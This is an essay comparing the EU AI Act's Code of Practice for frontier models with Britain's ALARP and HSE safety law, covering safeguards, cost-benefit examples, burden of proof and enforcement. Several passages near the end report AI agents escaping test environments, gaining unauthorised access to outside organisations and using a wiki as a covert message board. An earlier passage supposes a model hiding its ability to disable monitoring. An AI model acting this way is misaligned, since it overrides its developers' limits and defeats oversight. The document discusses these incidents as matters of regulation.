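A standard that follows the forefront of knowledge can still be too low if nobody knows how to control the risk. A provider could use the best available tests and safeguards and release a dangerous model anyway.

A study by Stelling and colleagues provides some evidence for this worry. The best commitments on information security would together score 74%, because companies can borrow methods from ordinary cybersecurity, but the figure for safeguards against misuse was only 40%. On measures against loss of control, the median company scored 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve their governance by adopting existing methods, but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

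The 2026 index's expert panel was similarly doubtful about studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning, two of the main techniques for supervising advanced models. These techniques may reveal that a model is planning something harmful, but the panel objected that "detection is not prevention".

Under the Code, using state-of-the-art methods is not enough, because the remaining risk must also be acceptable. Suppose the best available test cannot distinguish a model that is unable to disable its monitoring from one that is hiding the ability. A provider that uses this test meets the standard for testing but still lacks good grounds for calling the risk acceptable. It would have to restrict the model, limit what the model can do unsupervised, or wait.

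German nuclear law deals with the same problem more directly. In *Kalkar*, the Constitutional Court said that the chance of an accident must be as low as possible, and that the more serious the potential harm, the lower it must be. It also held that if a precaution scientists consider necessary is not yet technically possible, the authority must refuse the licence, even if the operator has done everything current engineering allows.

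The reply is weaker for the Code than for German nuclear law, because under the Code the provider writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to its own test results. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a provider's criteria are vague and its tests are poor, its finding that the risk is acceptable adds little protection.

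The Code gives the AI Office some grounds to object. Providers must justify their criteria and leave a safety margin, and they recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where the scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The Office could therefore insist on a larger margin when tests are less reliable. A provider that could not say how far its tests might have underestimated the model would then struggle to justify any margin.

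## Where would the two standards give different answers about the same model?

The two standards are most likely to give different answers about new safeguards. The EU's Code may require a proven but very expensive safeguard that no company uses yet, where the British test might not. The British test may require a company to try a cheap safeguard even if nobody knows whether it works, which the Code probably does not. The standards mostly give the same answer about safeguards that every company already uses, and about models that nobody can make safe enough.

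There would be much less room for disagreement if the AI Act already contained the British test, as at least one legal scholar believes.

### Does the AI Act already contain the British test?

While the Act was still in draft, Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted the EU to adopt something like the British test. They thought the Commission's wording, "as far as possible", was unworkable because a developer can always add "just one more" measure and so never knows when it has done enough. Cars would kill fewer people if nobody drove faster than 5 km/h, but no country sets that limit. They suggested ALARP as a possible "third way" between the Commission's wording and the Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". They thought the Parliament's wording was practicable only if other parts of the article softened it.

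They preferred ALARP to an even balance of cost and risk because some AI risks are improbable but extremely serious, and ALARP requires a company to spend more per unit of safety as the risk increases. Citing HSE, they write that some people use an exponential scale for this increase. HSE's guidance supports the increase but not the exponential scale.

The objection they take most seriously is that a reasonableness test lets a company with an interest in low costs decide how much danger the public should bear. They answer that regulators and the people affected should have a say in those judgements, and that stopping at the state of the art is no more neutral, because the largest companies have a great deal of influence over it. They note that in January 2023 Google announced it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept, in order to keep up with OpenAI.

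Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the final Act already works like ALARP. On this reading, the provider of a high-risk system must keep reducing risk until going further would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits", and a measure is "appropriate" unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The text of the Act does not support this. Neither the Act nor the Code adopts gross disproportion as a test, although the EU had written it into the Offshore Safety Directive eleven years before the Act. In three places where Teichmann states the rule, the footnotes cite a 2021 article about thresholds for investment risk, and in one case the Act as a whole, but no provision that contains the rule. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible" as a synonym for ALARP, an equation the Commission rejected for medical devices.

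Teichmann's best evidence is recital 64, under which providers' measures should be "proportionate and effective", but proportionality differs from the British test of gross disproportion. An even weighing of cost against benefit would excuse a company from a measure that costs two and a half times what it saves, whereas the British test would often require it. In Teichmann's illustrations, a provider must make a slight software change that prevents a serious failure but need not incur an enormous expense to remove a marginal risk. Any standard that takes account of cost would give those answers, so the illustrations do not help to choose between the two tests.

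Both papers are about high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so their arguments need testing before anyone applies them to general-purpose models. The complaint that an endless duty is unworkable applies to Article 55, which sets no stopping point. It applies less to the Code, because a signatory can arguably stop reducing risks once they are acceptable. The worry about commercial bias is stronger for models because providers write their own criteria for "acceptable". ALARP gives extra weight to severe risks, which would suit models that could contribute to mass casualties better than recruitment software.

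Teichmann's reading does not apply well to general-purpose models, because Recital 64 and the provisions on residual risk belong to the rules for high-risk systems, which do not bind model providers. The reading would have to rest on the word "appropriate" in the Code, which Samwald and colleagues define without reference to cost. There is a respectable case for imposing a British-style duty on model providers, but doing so would require a change in the law.

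### A hypothetical model and three safeguards

The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. A provider estimates that its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that does €50 billion of harm. The expected harm is therefore €5 million a year. The provider is considering three safeguards:

- **Measure A**, which all providers use, costs €1 million a year and halves the risk.
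- **Measure B**, which researchers have proven but no provider uses, costs €40 million a year and removes 80% of the risk that remains after A.
- **Measure C**, an alternative to B, costs €3 million a year. Nobody has tested it, but it might halve the risk that remains after A.

| Measure | Cost per year | Expected harm prevented per year | Cost ÷ benefit | Yearly chance of disaster afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
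| A | €1 million | €2.5 million | 0.4 | 1 in 20,000 |
| A, then B | €40 million for B | €2 million by B | 20 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A, then C | €3 million for C | €1.25 million by C, if it works | 2.4 | 1 in 40,000, if it works |

Britain has no such duty for AI models, so the example assumes Parliament has created one and the regulator uses HSE's methods. It also assumes the provider has signed the Code. The answers would then be roughly as follows.

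| Measure | British test | Code, if the risk is unacceptable without the measure | Code, if the risk is already acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Must take it | Must take it or an equally good substitute | Probably must take it |
| B | May refuse it only if the 1 in 10,000 estimate is cautious | Must take it or withhold the model | Depends on how one reads the Code |
| C | Probably must take it | Cannot rely on it until tests show that it works | Optional |

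The British calculation works only if the €50 billion represents harm to people. HSE counts deaths, injuries, illness, some environmental damage and the cost of emergency measures such as evacuation. It does not count other companies' lost profits or damage to an election. If a model could manipulate millions of voters without injuring anyone, any safeguard against this would have almost no benefit under HSE's list, whereas the Code specifically requires providers to set risk tiers for harmful manipulation. A British duty for AI would need a longer list of harms before anyone could compare the two standards on that kind of risk.

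At HSE's value for a death, €50 billion corresponds to more than 25,000 deaths. If those deaths were spread evenly across the EU's 450 million people, each person's chance of dying this way would be about 1 in 180 million a year, far below the 1 in a million at which HSE normally stops asking for further measures. But HSE also considers public concern about a risk, and a disaster on this scale would cause a great deal. The example therefore treats the risk as tolerable, so the provider has to keep looking for reasonably practicable measures. A regulator might well judge the risk intolerable, in which case it would not take cost into account.

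### Measure A: what everyone already does

The provider must take A under the British test because A prevents expected harm worth two and a half times its cost. It would probably have to take A even if the cost far exceeded the benefit. If the chance of disaster were only 1 in a million, A would prevent €25,000 of expected harm a year for €1 million, so its cost would be 40 times its benefit. But a regulator could recognise a safeguard as good practice if the whole industry uses it, and the provider could not then rely on the ratio to refuse it.

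Under the Code, A is almost certainly best practice. If the risk is unacceptable without A, the provider needs A or something as good. If the provider claims the risk is acceptable without A, no provision specifically requires A, but the provider would still have to convince the AI Office that a safeguard all its competitors consider worth having is unnecessary for a comparable model. Recital (a) of the Code makes that harder because it sets the usual expectation at the state of the art, which is above best practice.

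The two standards give the same result here, but the British one is more direct. Once a regulator has recognised A, an inspector need not discuss how dangerous this model is.

### Measure B: proven, expensive and unused

B costs 20 times what it saves. The highest factor in HSE's rules of thumb is 10, for high risks to the public, so the provider seems entitled to refuse B.

That conclusion is open to doubt. HSE called a factor above 10 "unlikely" when discussing an explosion that would kill 20 people, and the disaster in this example is more than a thousand times worse. In slides from a meeting of UKOPA (2006), the association of British onshore pipeline operators, the factor is "rarely" more than about 30, and by that figure a ratio of 20 is not clearly grossly disproportionate. The slides have no legal authority, but they suggest that people who do these calculations professionally have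 not treated 10 as an upper limit.

The estimates are also uncertain. A ratio of 20 is only twice 10, and HSE warns that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 3,333, the ratio would be below 7 and the provider would have to take B. The provider can refuse B only if 1 in 10,000 is already a pessimistic estimate.

The result could also depend on which costs and benefits are counted. The provider may include sales lost because B slows the model, as HSE allows companies to count continuing losses of production. It must also subtract B's savings and count every safety benefit. If B reduces the provider's spending on dealing with fraud by €10 million a year, the net cost falls to €30 million. If B also prevents €1 million of unrelated injuries, the benefit rises to €3 million. The ratio is then 10, so a provider applying a factor of 10 could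 no longer refuse B.

The provider might prefer to compare B with C. B costs €37 million more than C and prevents only €750,000 more harm, a cost-to-benefit ratio of about 49. But HSE normally requires a company to compare each option with its present situation instead.

Under the Code, B counts as the state of the art. Whether this provider must use it depends first on how much risk the provider has declared acceptable. Suppose two providers have each added to their capability tiers a limit on the annual chance of such a disaster, one of 1 in 15,000 and the other of 1 in 50,000. With A in place, the chance is 1 in 20,000, so the first provider may release the model without B but the second may not. C would not be enough for the second provider, because it could reduce the chance only to 1 in 40,000. That provider cannot use B's €40 million cost as a defence, and must pay for B, find something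 as good or keep the model off the market.

A safety margin could change the first provider's answer. If the provider allows for its estimate being wrong by a factor of 3, 1 in 20,000 becomes about 1 in 6,700, which breaches its own limit. With B, the risk after the same adjustment is about 1 in 33,000, which is within the limit. Doubt about the estimate can therefore make B necessary under the Code, just as it weakens the case for refusing B under the British test. However, the British factor of 3 comes from HSE's checklist, while the Code lets the provider choose the size of the margin, as long as it is "appropriate".

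If the risk is acceptable even with the margin, an official could still cite recital (a), under which appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art. The provider could reply that "often" allows exceptions and that this case is one.

The provider has the better argument on the wording. In the European Commission's published text of Measure 1.2, the full assessment has four steps, and the provider adds safety or security mitigations in the last step only if it has not found the risks acceptable. Measure 1.2 also requires providers to implement mitigations continuously, which gives the official some support, but that duty depends on the results of the assessments. An official who wanted B would probably do better to challenge the 1 in 15,000 limit itself, which the provider has to justify. It would be hard to explain why the public should accept that limit when a competitor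 works to 1 in 50,000.

If the AI Office ordered B anyway, the provider could argue under general EU law that spending €40 million to prevent €2 million of expected harm is disproportionate. This argument would be stronger than in Britain, where a ratio of 20 to 1 is borderline, because the ordinary EU proportionality test has no fixed weighting towards safety. But EU judges give public health precedence over economic interests, and more than 25,000 lives would be at stake. No court has decided a case like this under Article 55.

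### Measure C: cheap and untested

If C worked, it would cost 2.4 times what it saved. That is well within a factor of 10, so the British test would require C if the provider could be confident that it works. The provider cannot be confident of that, but uncertainty alone does not excuse it from adopting C. If C had an even chance of working, the expected benefit would be €625,000 and C would cost 4.8 times that. At a factor of 10, the provider must adopt C if the chance that it works is at least 24%.

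This assumes the factor for high risks to the public. At a factor of 3, which HSE's nuclear directorate starts from for workers, C would need at least an 80% chance of working. At a factor of 2, the provider could refuse C even if it was certain to work. The provider would also have to deduct any harm C might do from its benefit, for instance if it gave staff false confidence or broke another safeguard. A sensible regulator would probably ask for a trial first, which would cost less than €3 million and show whether the rest was worth spending.

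Under the Code, C is neither best practice nor clearly the state of the art, because nobody has shown that it works. A provider may still use C, since the definition of "appropriate" leaves room for "more innovative" methods and Measure 5.1 includes "other emerging safety mitigations" among its examples. But no provision requires a provider to try a promising measure just because it is cheap. If the risk is already acceptable, C is optional. If the risk is unacceptable, installing C does not resolve that until tests show that C withstands attempts to get around it. A provider that relies on C to comply must also keep a record of why it chose C.

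The two standards could therefore rank the safeguards in opposite orders for a provider that can show its estimate is cautious. Under the British test, the provider would have to try C but could refuse B. Under the Code, it might have to adopt B and could not use C as a substitute. The British test multiplies a safeguard's effect by the chance that it works, so a safeguard that will probably fail can still be worth adopting if its price is low enough. The Code depends much more on evidence that the safeguard works, and hardly at all on its price.

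This gap in the Code matters because safety research on advanced models produces many cheap ideas and few proven ones. The British test has a weakness here too. Twenty untested ideas like C could each pass it separately, and a provider could spend €60 million a year on them and find that most do nothing.

### If the chance is 1 in 100

Now suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, and nothing else changes. The expected harm is €500 million a year. A halves it to €250 million, and B then prevents €200 million of that for the same €40 million. B's ratio of cost to benefit falls from 20 to 0.2, so no disproportion factor could justify refusing it.

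| Yearly chance of disaster before any safeguard | Expected harm that B prevents per year | B's cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | €20,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | €2 million | 20 |
| 1 in 5,000 | €4 million | 10 |
| 1 in 500 | €40 million | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | €200 million | 0.2 |

With a factor of 10, the British answer changes at 1 in 5,000. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented AI disaster well enough to say whether a model is above or below that. Suppose ten similar models had each run for three years without a disaster. That record would be 99.7% likely if the true chance were 1 in 10,000 a year for each model, and still 74% likely if it were 1 in 100. Thirty years of combined experience would therefore barely distinguish a model whose provider may be able to refuse B from one whose provider plainly cannot.

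Expert judgement does not settle it either. Suppose three experts put the chance at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The middle estimate gives B a ratio of 20. The average, nearly all of which comes from the most pessimistic estimate, is about 1 in 300 and gives a ratio of 0.6. A provider that wanted to avoid B would choose the middle estimate, and could defend that as a way of ignoring extreme opinions. The average is the better choice here, since the pessimist may be right and the harm would then be enormous.

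HSE's precautionary rules also favour B, so in practice a British regulator and the provider would argue more about whether the disaster was credible enough to plan for than about the ratio.

The Code makes providers estimate probability too, but its capability tiers make the choice of safeguards depend less on that estimate. Testers can measure how many simulated company networks a model breaks into much more accurately than anyone can measure the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. Once a model reaches a tier, the provider has to apply that tier's safeguards, even if its staff disagree about the odds. The provider still has to estimate how dangerous a model in each tier is, but it does so before it has a particular launch to protect.

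The Code also has a counterpart to HSE's sensitivity analysis. Under Measure 7.2, a provider must report the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which its justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. The provider in the example ought to tell the AI Office that its case for going without B fails if the chance is three times higher than it thinks. The Code also treats serious near misses, including those involving similar models from other companies, as possible grounds for reassessing a Framework. This is useful because near misses are likely to be the most relevant data available before a disaster.

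### When no known measure is enough

B is compulsory in Britain at 1 in 100, but it may not be enough. A and B together reduce the chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000 a year, which is five times HSE's limit for industrial accidents that kill 50 people or more. If a regulator applied that limit to AI, a provider that knew of no further safeguard would have to change the model or stop.

The provider could not defend itself by showing that it had taken every reasonably practicable measure, because HSE does not accept cost as an excuse for an intolerable risk. That rule is HSE policy and is not in the 1974 Act, so a provider might ask a court to hold that the statutory duty requires nothing beyond reasonably practicable measures. The court could avoid that question by treating withdrawal of the model as another possible measure and weighing its cost, but it would then again have to compare money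 with a disputed probability.

Under the Code, the provider compares the remaining risk with its own limit. A 1 in 1,000 chance exceeds both limits in the example, so Measure 4.2 would stop both providers from releasing the model or using it themselves.

The EU standard works only if the provider sets a meaningful limit on risk, whereas in Britain the regulator publishes the limit and a company cannot loosen it. In the EU, a provider whose criteria tolerated a 1 in 500 chance could find the same model acceptable, and the AI Office would have to challenge the criteria before it could challenge the release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission can also act without the provider's agreement, for instance by recalling a model.

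Whether the benefits that the public loses when a company withholds a model should count as a cost is disputed.

A provider might still argue that a risk is acceptable because nobody knows how to reduce it further. Teichmann first writes that a provider should not deploy a high-risk system if even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk. But a later example about an electricity grid suggests that a provider might defend an unsolved risk as ALARP, and so as acceptable, until somebody finds a solution. Here Teichmann confuses how hard the provider has tried with how much danger is left. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, who are more sympathetic to ALARP than most EU officials have been, reject that defence. They write that reducing a system's risks as far as possible does not justify releasing it if the remaining risk is still intolerable when weighed against its benefits.

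## Who must prove compliance, and what happens if a provider falls short?

In a British prosecution, the company must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In the EU, the Commission must prove that a provider broke the AI Act before imposing a fine. However, a provider that has signed the Code must already have explained in writing why it thought its model safe enough to release. British courts can send individuals to prison, while the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and take its model off the market.

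The comparison is partly hypothetical, because Britain's 1974 Act probably covers only some of what AI developers do.

### Section 40

Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, if someone is charged with failing to do something so far as is reasonably practicable, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In most criminal trials, the prosecution must prove everything beyond reasonable doubt. Under section 40, the accused must show only that the defence is more likely than not to be true.

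In *Chargot* (2008), where a dumper truck had overturned and killed its driver, the House of Lords held that the prosecution must still prove that the employer's work exposed someone to a real risk, not a trivial or fanciful one. A death at work will often be enough to prove this. Prosecutors need not identify what the employer should have done differently.

This first step would matter a great deal for AI. If a model had already helped someone disrupt a hospital, prosecutors could point to the affected patients, but if the alleged danger were a catastrophe that has never happened, they would have to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the risk is real before they could rely on section 40.

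In February 1975, an MP asked the government to put the whole burden of proof on the prosecution. Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975) records that Harold Walker, an employment minister, refused because the Act already required defendants to consider which precautions were practicable. An employer that has done this can produce its reasoning in court, and failing to do it is itself a breach of duty.

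The usual objection to section 40 is that it conflicts with the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *R v Davies* in 2002, partly because the accused normally knows far more than the prosecution about what it could have done, and partly because the offence did not carry a prison sentence. The second reason no longer holds. As SHP explains, the maximum penalty was an unlimited fine until the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 allowed prison sentences. Courts have continued to apply section 40.

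Walker's argument applies quite well to an AI developer, because the developer has the model, the test results and the staff who built it. The argument is weaker where nobody knows how likely a disaster is. A mine owner can prove what it would cost to prop up a roof and roughly how often roofs fall, but a developer may know exactly what a second monitoring system would cost and still be unable to prove that the risk is small.

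### Penalties and notices in Britain

A company convicted of breaching its general duties faces an unlimited fine. An individual can go to prison for up to two years. A director or manager is also guilty if they consented to or connived in the company's offence, or if it resulted from their neglect.

Sentencing guidelines for England and Wales, in force since 2016, tie the fine to turnover. For a company with a turnover of £50 million or more, the range for the worst cases goes up to £10 million, but judges may exceed it for a very large company. Judges should also take away whatever the company gained by not complying. Without this rule, a developer that saved €40 million a year by omitting an expensive safeguard would profit even after paying a £10 million fine.

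An HSE inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice without waiting for an accident or a trial. The notice stops the activity until the company deals with the problem, but the company can appeal to a tribunal. In one case, inspectors found corrosion on the stairways to a helicopter deck on a Chevron oil platform in the North Sea and closed them, but later tests showed that the metal was strong enough. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the tribunal may consider evidence that was not available to the inspector.

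### Does the 1974 Act apply to AI developers?

Section 3 is the broadest of the duties that might apply. It requires an employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its "undertaking" does not expose non-employees to risks to their health or safety. An undertaking is roughly whatever the organisation does, including research. An employer can breach this duty even if nobody is hurt. In a 1993 case about bacteria in a cooling system at the Science Museum in London, the Court of Appeal held that a possibility of danger to the public was enough.

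Suppose a developer in London tests an AI agent on its own computers, and the agent escapes and disables a hospital's records system. Section 3 would fit this case fairly well, because the test was part of the developer's work and endangered patients. If a customer deliberately used a released model to disable the same system, a court would first have to decide whether the danger came from how the developer ran its business or from what the customer chose to do.

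Section 3 would exclude many other cases because of two limits. It protects only health and safety, so it does not cover a model that manipulates voters or empties bank accounts. It is also a duty on employers operating in Great Britain, so a company that trains and runs its models in California could argue that its undertaking is there. The AI Act avoids that argument because it explicitly applies wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

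Section 6 requires designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers of any "article for use at work" to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe, and to carry out any research needed to discover its risks. Many people want AI developers to have this kind of duty to look for unknown dangers. But the Act defines an article for use at work as "plant" (which includes machinery, equipment and appliances) or a component of plant.

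The software that steers a warehouse robot is arguably a component of the robot, but a language model that an office worker uses through a web browser looks much less like an article. English judges have also struggled to decide whether software counts as "goods" in commercial law. In 1996 a Court of Appeal judge suggested that a disk containing a program does, but that the program alone does not. The EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in 2021, holding that software supplied by download can be goods under the rules on commercial agents. Neither decision was about workplace safety, so section 6 is an uncertain basis for regulating general-purpose models.

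HSE describes a narrower role for itself than section 3 might allow. It regulates the use of AI where that affects health and safety in the workplaces it covers, and AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery and products. An employer that uses AI in a way that affects safety must assess the risks, including those from cyberattacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE wants to reach a point where AI risk "is no longer novel" and companies manage it like any other risk.

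*A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (HSE Network, 2026) dates this position to January 2026. The position puts the duty mainly on the business that uses the AI. A chemical company that lets a language model adjust its valves must control the risk, but HSE does not suggest it will inspect the laboratory that trained the model. For 2026/27, HSE plans new guidance on how existing law applies to AI, and research on how relying on AI affects staff performance at major-hazard sites. It has also worked on AI in process safety with support from the AI Security Institute.

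A duty on frontier developers would therefore need new legislation. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission enforces Article 55 itself, through the AI Office. Four articles give it most of its powers over model providers.

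| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its legal basis and purpose |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | The information already obtained is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require mitigation, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For mitigation, an evaluation must have raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
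| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Before ordering the €40 million monitoring system from the earlier example, the Commission would therefore have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern. It may then open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments, such as a cheaper filter. The Commission can make those commitments binding, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

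The Commission can fine a provider solely for refusing access to its model or giving a misleading answer to a request for information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which would pay for the monitoring system for 15 years. For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, it is €15 million, so small companies can be fined a much larger share of their turnover, in this case 15%. The fine must still be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

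A separate regulation governs the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it includes rules on how providers give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a provider can see the file and respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

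The Digital Omnibus also gave the Commission exclusive supervision of AI systems built on the same company's model, so a provider that runs a chatbot on its own model answers to the AI Office for both. The procedural rules for those systems were still in draft in October. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

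### Who has to prove what in the EU

The AI Act has no equivalent of section 40. Under general EU law, an authority must prove an infringement before it can punish a company, and the Court of Justice has applied the presumption of innocence to the large fines that the Commission imposes on cartels. The same principle should apply to fines under Article 101. The Commission lost in 2007 because it had not proved its case, and here it would have to show what Article 55 required of the provider and that the provider intentionally or negligently did less.

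Negligence may be the hardest of these to prove in the early cases. If the provider could not have known that Article 55 required a particular safeguard, it can reasonably argue that omitting it was not negligent. That argument weakens each time the AI Office publishes guidance or tells the provider that its safeguards are inadequate.

The Commission can, however, make the provider supply much of the evidence. In *Orkem*, a 1989 cartel case, the Court of Justice held that a company must provide facts and documents even if they help establish an infringement, although the Commission cannot force it to admit one. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a provider would have to hand over the results of an internal test that showed its filter failing, but would not have to answer a question such as "Why did you break Article 55?"

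### What signing the Code changes

A signatory of the Code creates much of this evidence in advance, in its Framework and its report on each model. Measure 10.1 also requires the signatory to record why it chose any best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer method that it relies on to comply. It must keep the documentation for at least ten years, but doesn't have to collect it in one place until the AI Office asks.

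A provider's records can help either side. A provider that tested three filters and explained why it chose the second has a reasonable answer to an accusation of negligence. But if its records show that staff recommended the third filter and managers rejected it to meet a launch date, those records would be the Commission's strongest evidence.

Signing the Code helps a provider demonstrate compliance, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. The Commission can still find that a signatory has breached Article 55, for instance because its criteria for acceptable risk were too lenient. Breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically infringe the Act, though a provider would find it hard to explain. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a provider has made under the Code, so signatories may be fined less.

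Because xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, it must show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which signed none of the Code, must do so for all its obligations.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the differences. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. In practice, a company outside the Code, such as Meta, still has to argue its case against the Code's standard. A British company that departs from an Approved Code of Practice is in a somewhat similar position, except that it bears a formal burden of proof in court.

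### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On safety, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.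 If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it still doesn't answer.

Virkkunen said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In early September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. By then both companies had reported serious incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

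OpenAI also filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, declined to say when the report had arrived. On 11 September he told the companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen, who recounts these exchanges, adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

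Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the EU was investigating both companies over the break-ins. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirmed the requests on 25 November. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and whether the EU was affected. The Scientific Panel, whose members the Commission had appointed in June, contributed questions.

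No fine, recall or order to restrict a model had become public by early December 2026, and the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against a model provider. As far as outsiders can tell, the "investigation" reported in the press therefore consists of a set of compulsory questions.

The companies' best defence may be the Act's exemption for research and testing before release, which doesn't depend on how good their safeguards were. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts these incidents beyond the Act's reach. Their argument is strong for a model that was still unreleased, but much weaker if the model was already available in the EU. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but it is hard to apply those words to a test that the developer meant to keep inside a closed environment.

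The 1974 Act has no such exemption. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a research laboratory there. HSE prosecuted the university, and although magistrates acquitted it the following year, the Act clearly applied to research. A British duty modelled on section 3 would cover an AI agent that escaped during a test in London, even if the developer never released the model.

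The AI Office also has more to do than its staff can easily manage. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 people work on AI safety, while the Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit. Outside complaints may help. Since the end of July, companies that build products on someone else's model have been able to complain through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers.

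### When the evidence is evenly balanced

When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses, and this will happen often with frontier AI. For example, measure B is a proven safeguard that costs €40 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, a British provider may refuse it only if the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 5,000. Suppose experts are evenly divided over whether the chance is below that figure. If the prosecution has proved that the risk is real, the provider should be convicted, because it cannot show that refusing B was probably justified.

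In the EU, the same evidence would probably not support a fine for failing to install B. The Commission would have to prove that the risk was unacceptable without B, and half the experts disagree.

The Commission would do better to accuse the provider of assessing the risk badly. It could argue that the provider had no basis for its estimate, left too small a safety margin, or used an outdated test. The AI Office can check each claim against the provider's report without establishing the true chance of a disaster. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks as well as mitigate them, so a poor assessment can be an infringement even if the model turns out to be harmless.

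The Commission also needs less evidence to restrict a model than to fine its provider. It can require mitigation if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", and under the precautionary principle EU courts let authorities act on serious risks before the science is settled. The Commission could therefore be justified in making a provider install B but unable to fine it for not installing B sooner.

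The British burden of proof is heavier for the company, but it applies only once HSE has a case and decides to prosecute. Until then, an ordinary employer does not have to send HSE its reasons for rejecting a measure. Operators of major-hazard sites, however, must submit safety reports. A British law for frontier AI could combine both approaches by requiring developers to submit a safety case before release and, if HSE or another regulator later prosecuted, to prove that the measures they had rejected were grossly disproportionate.
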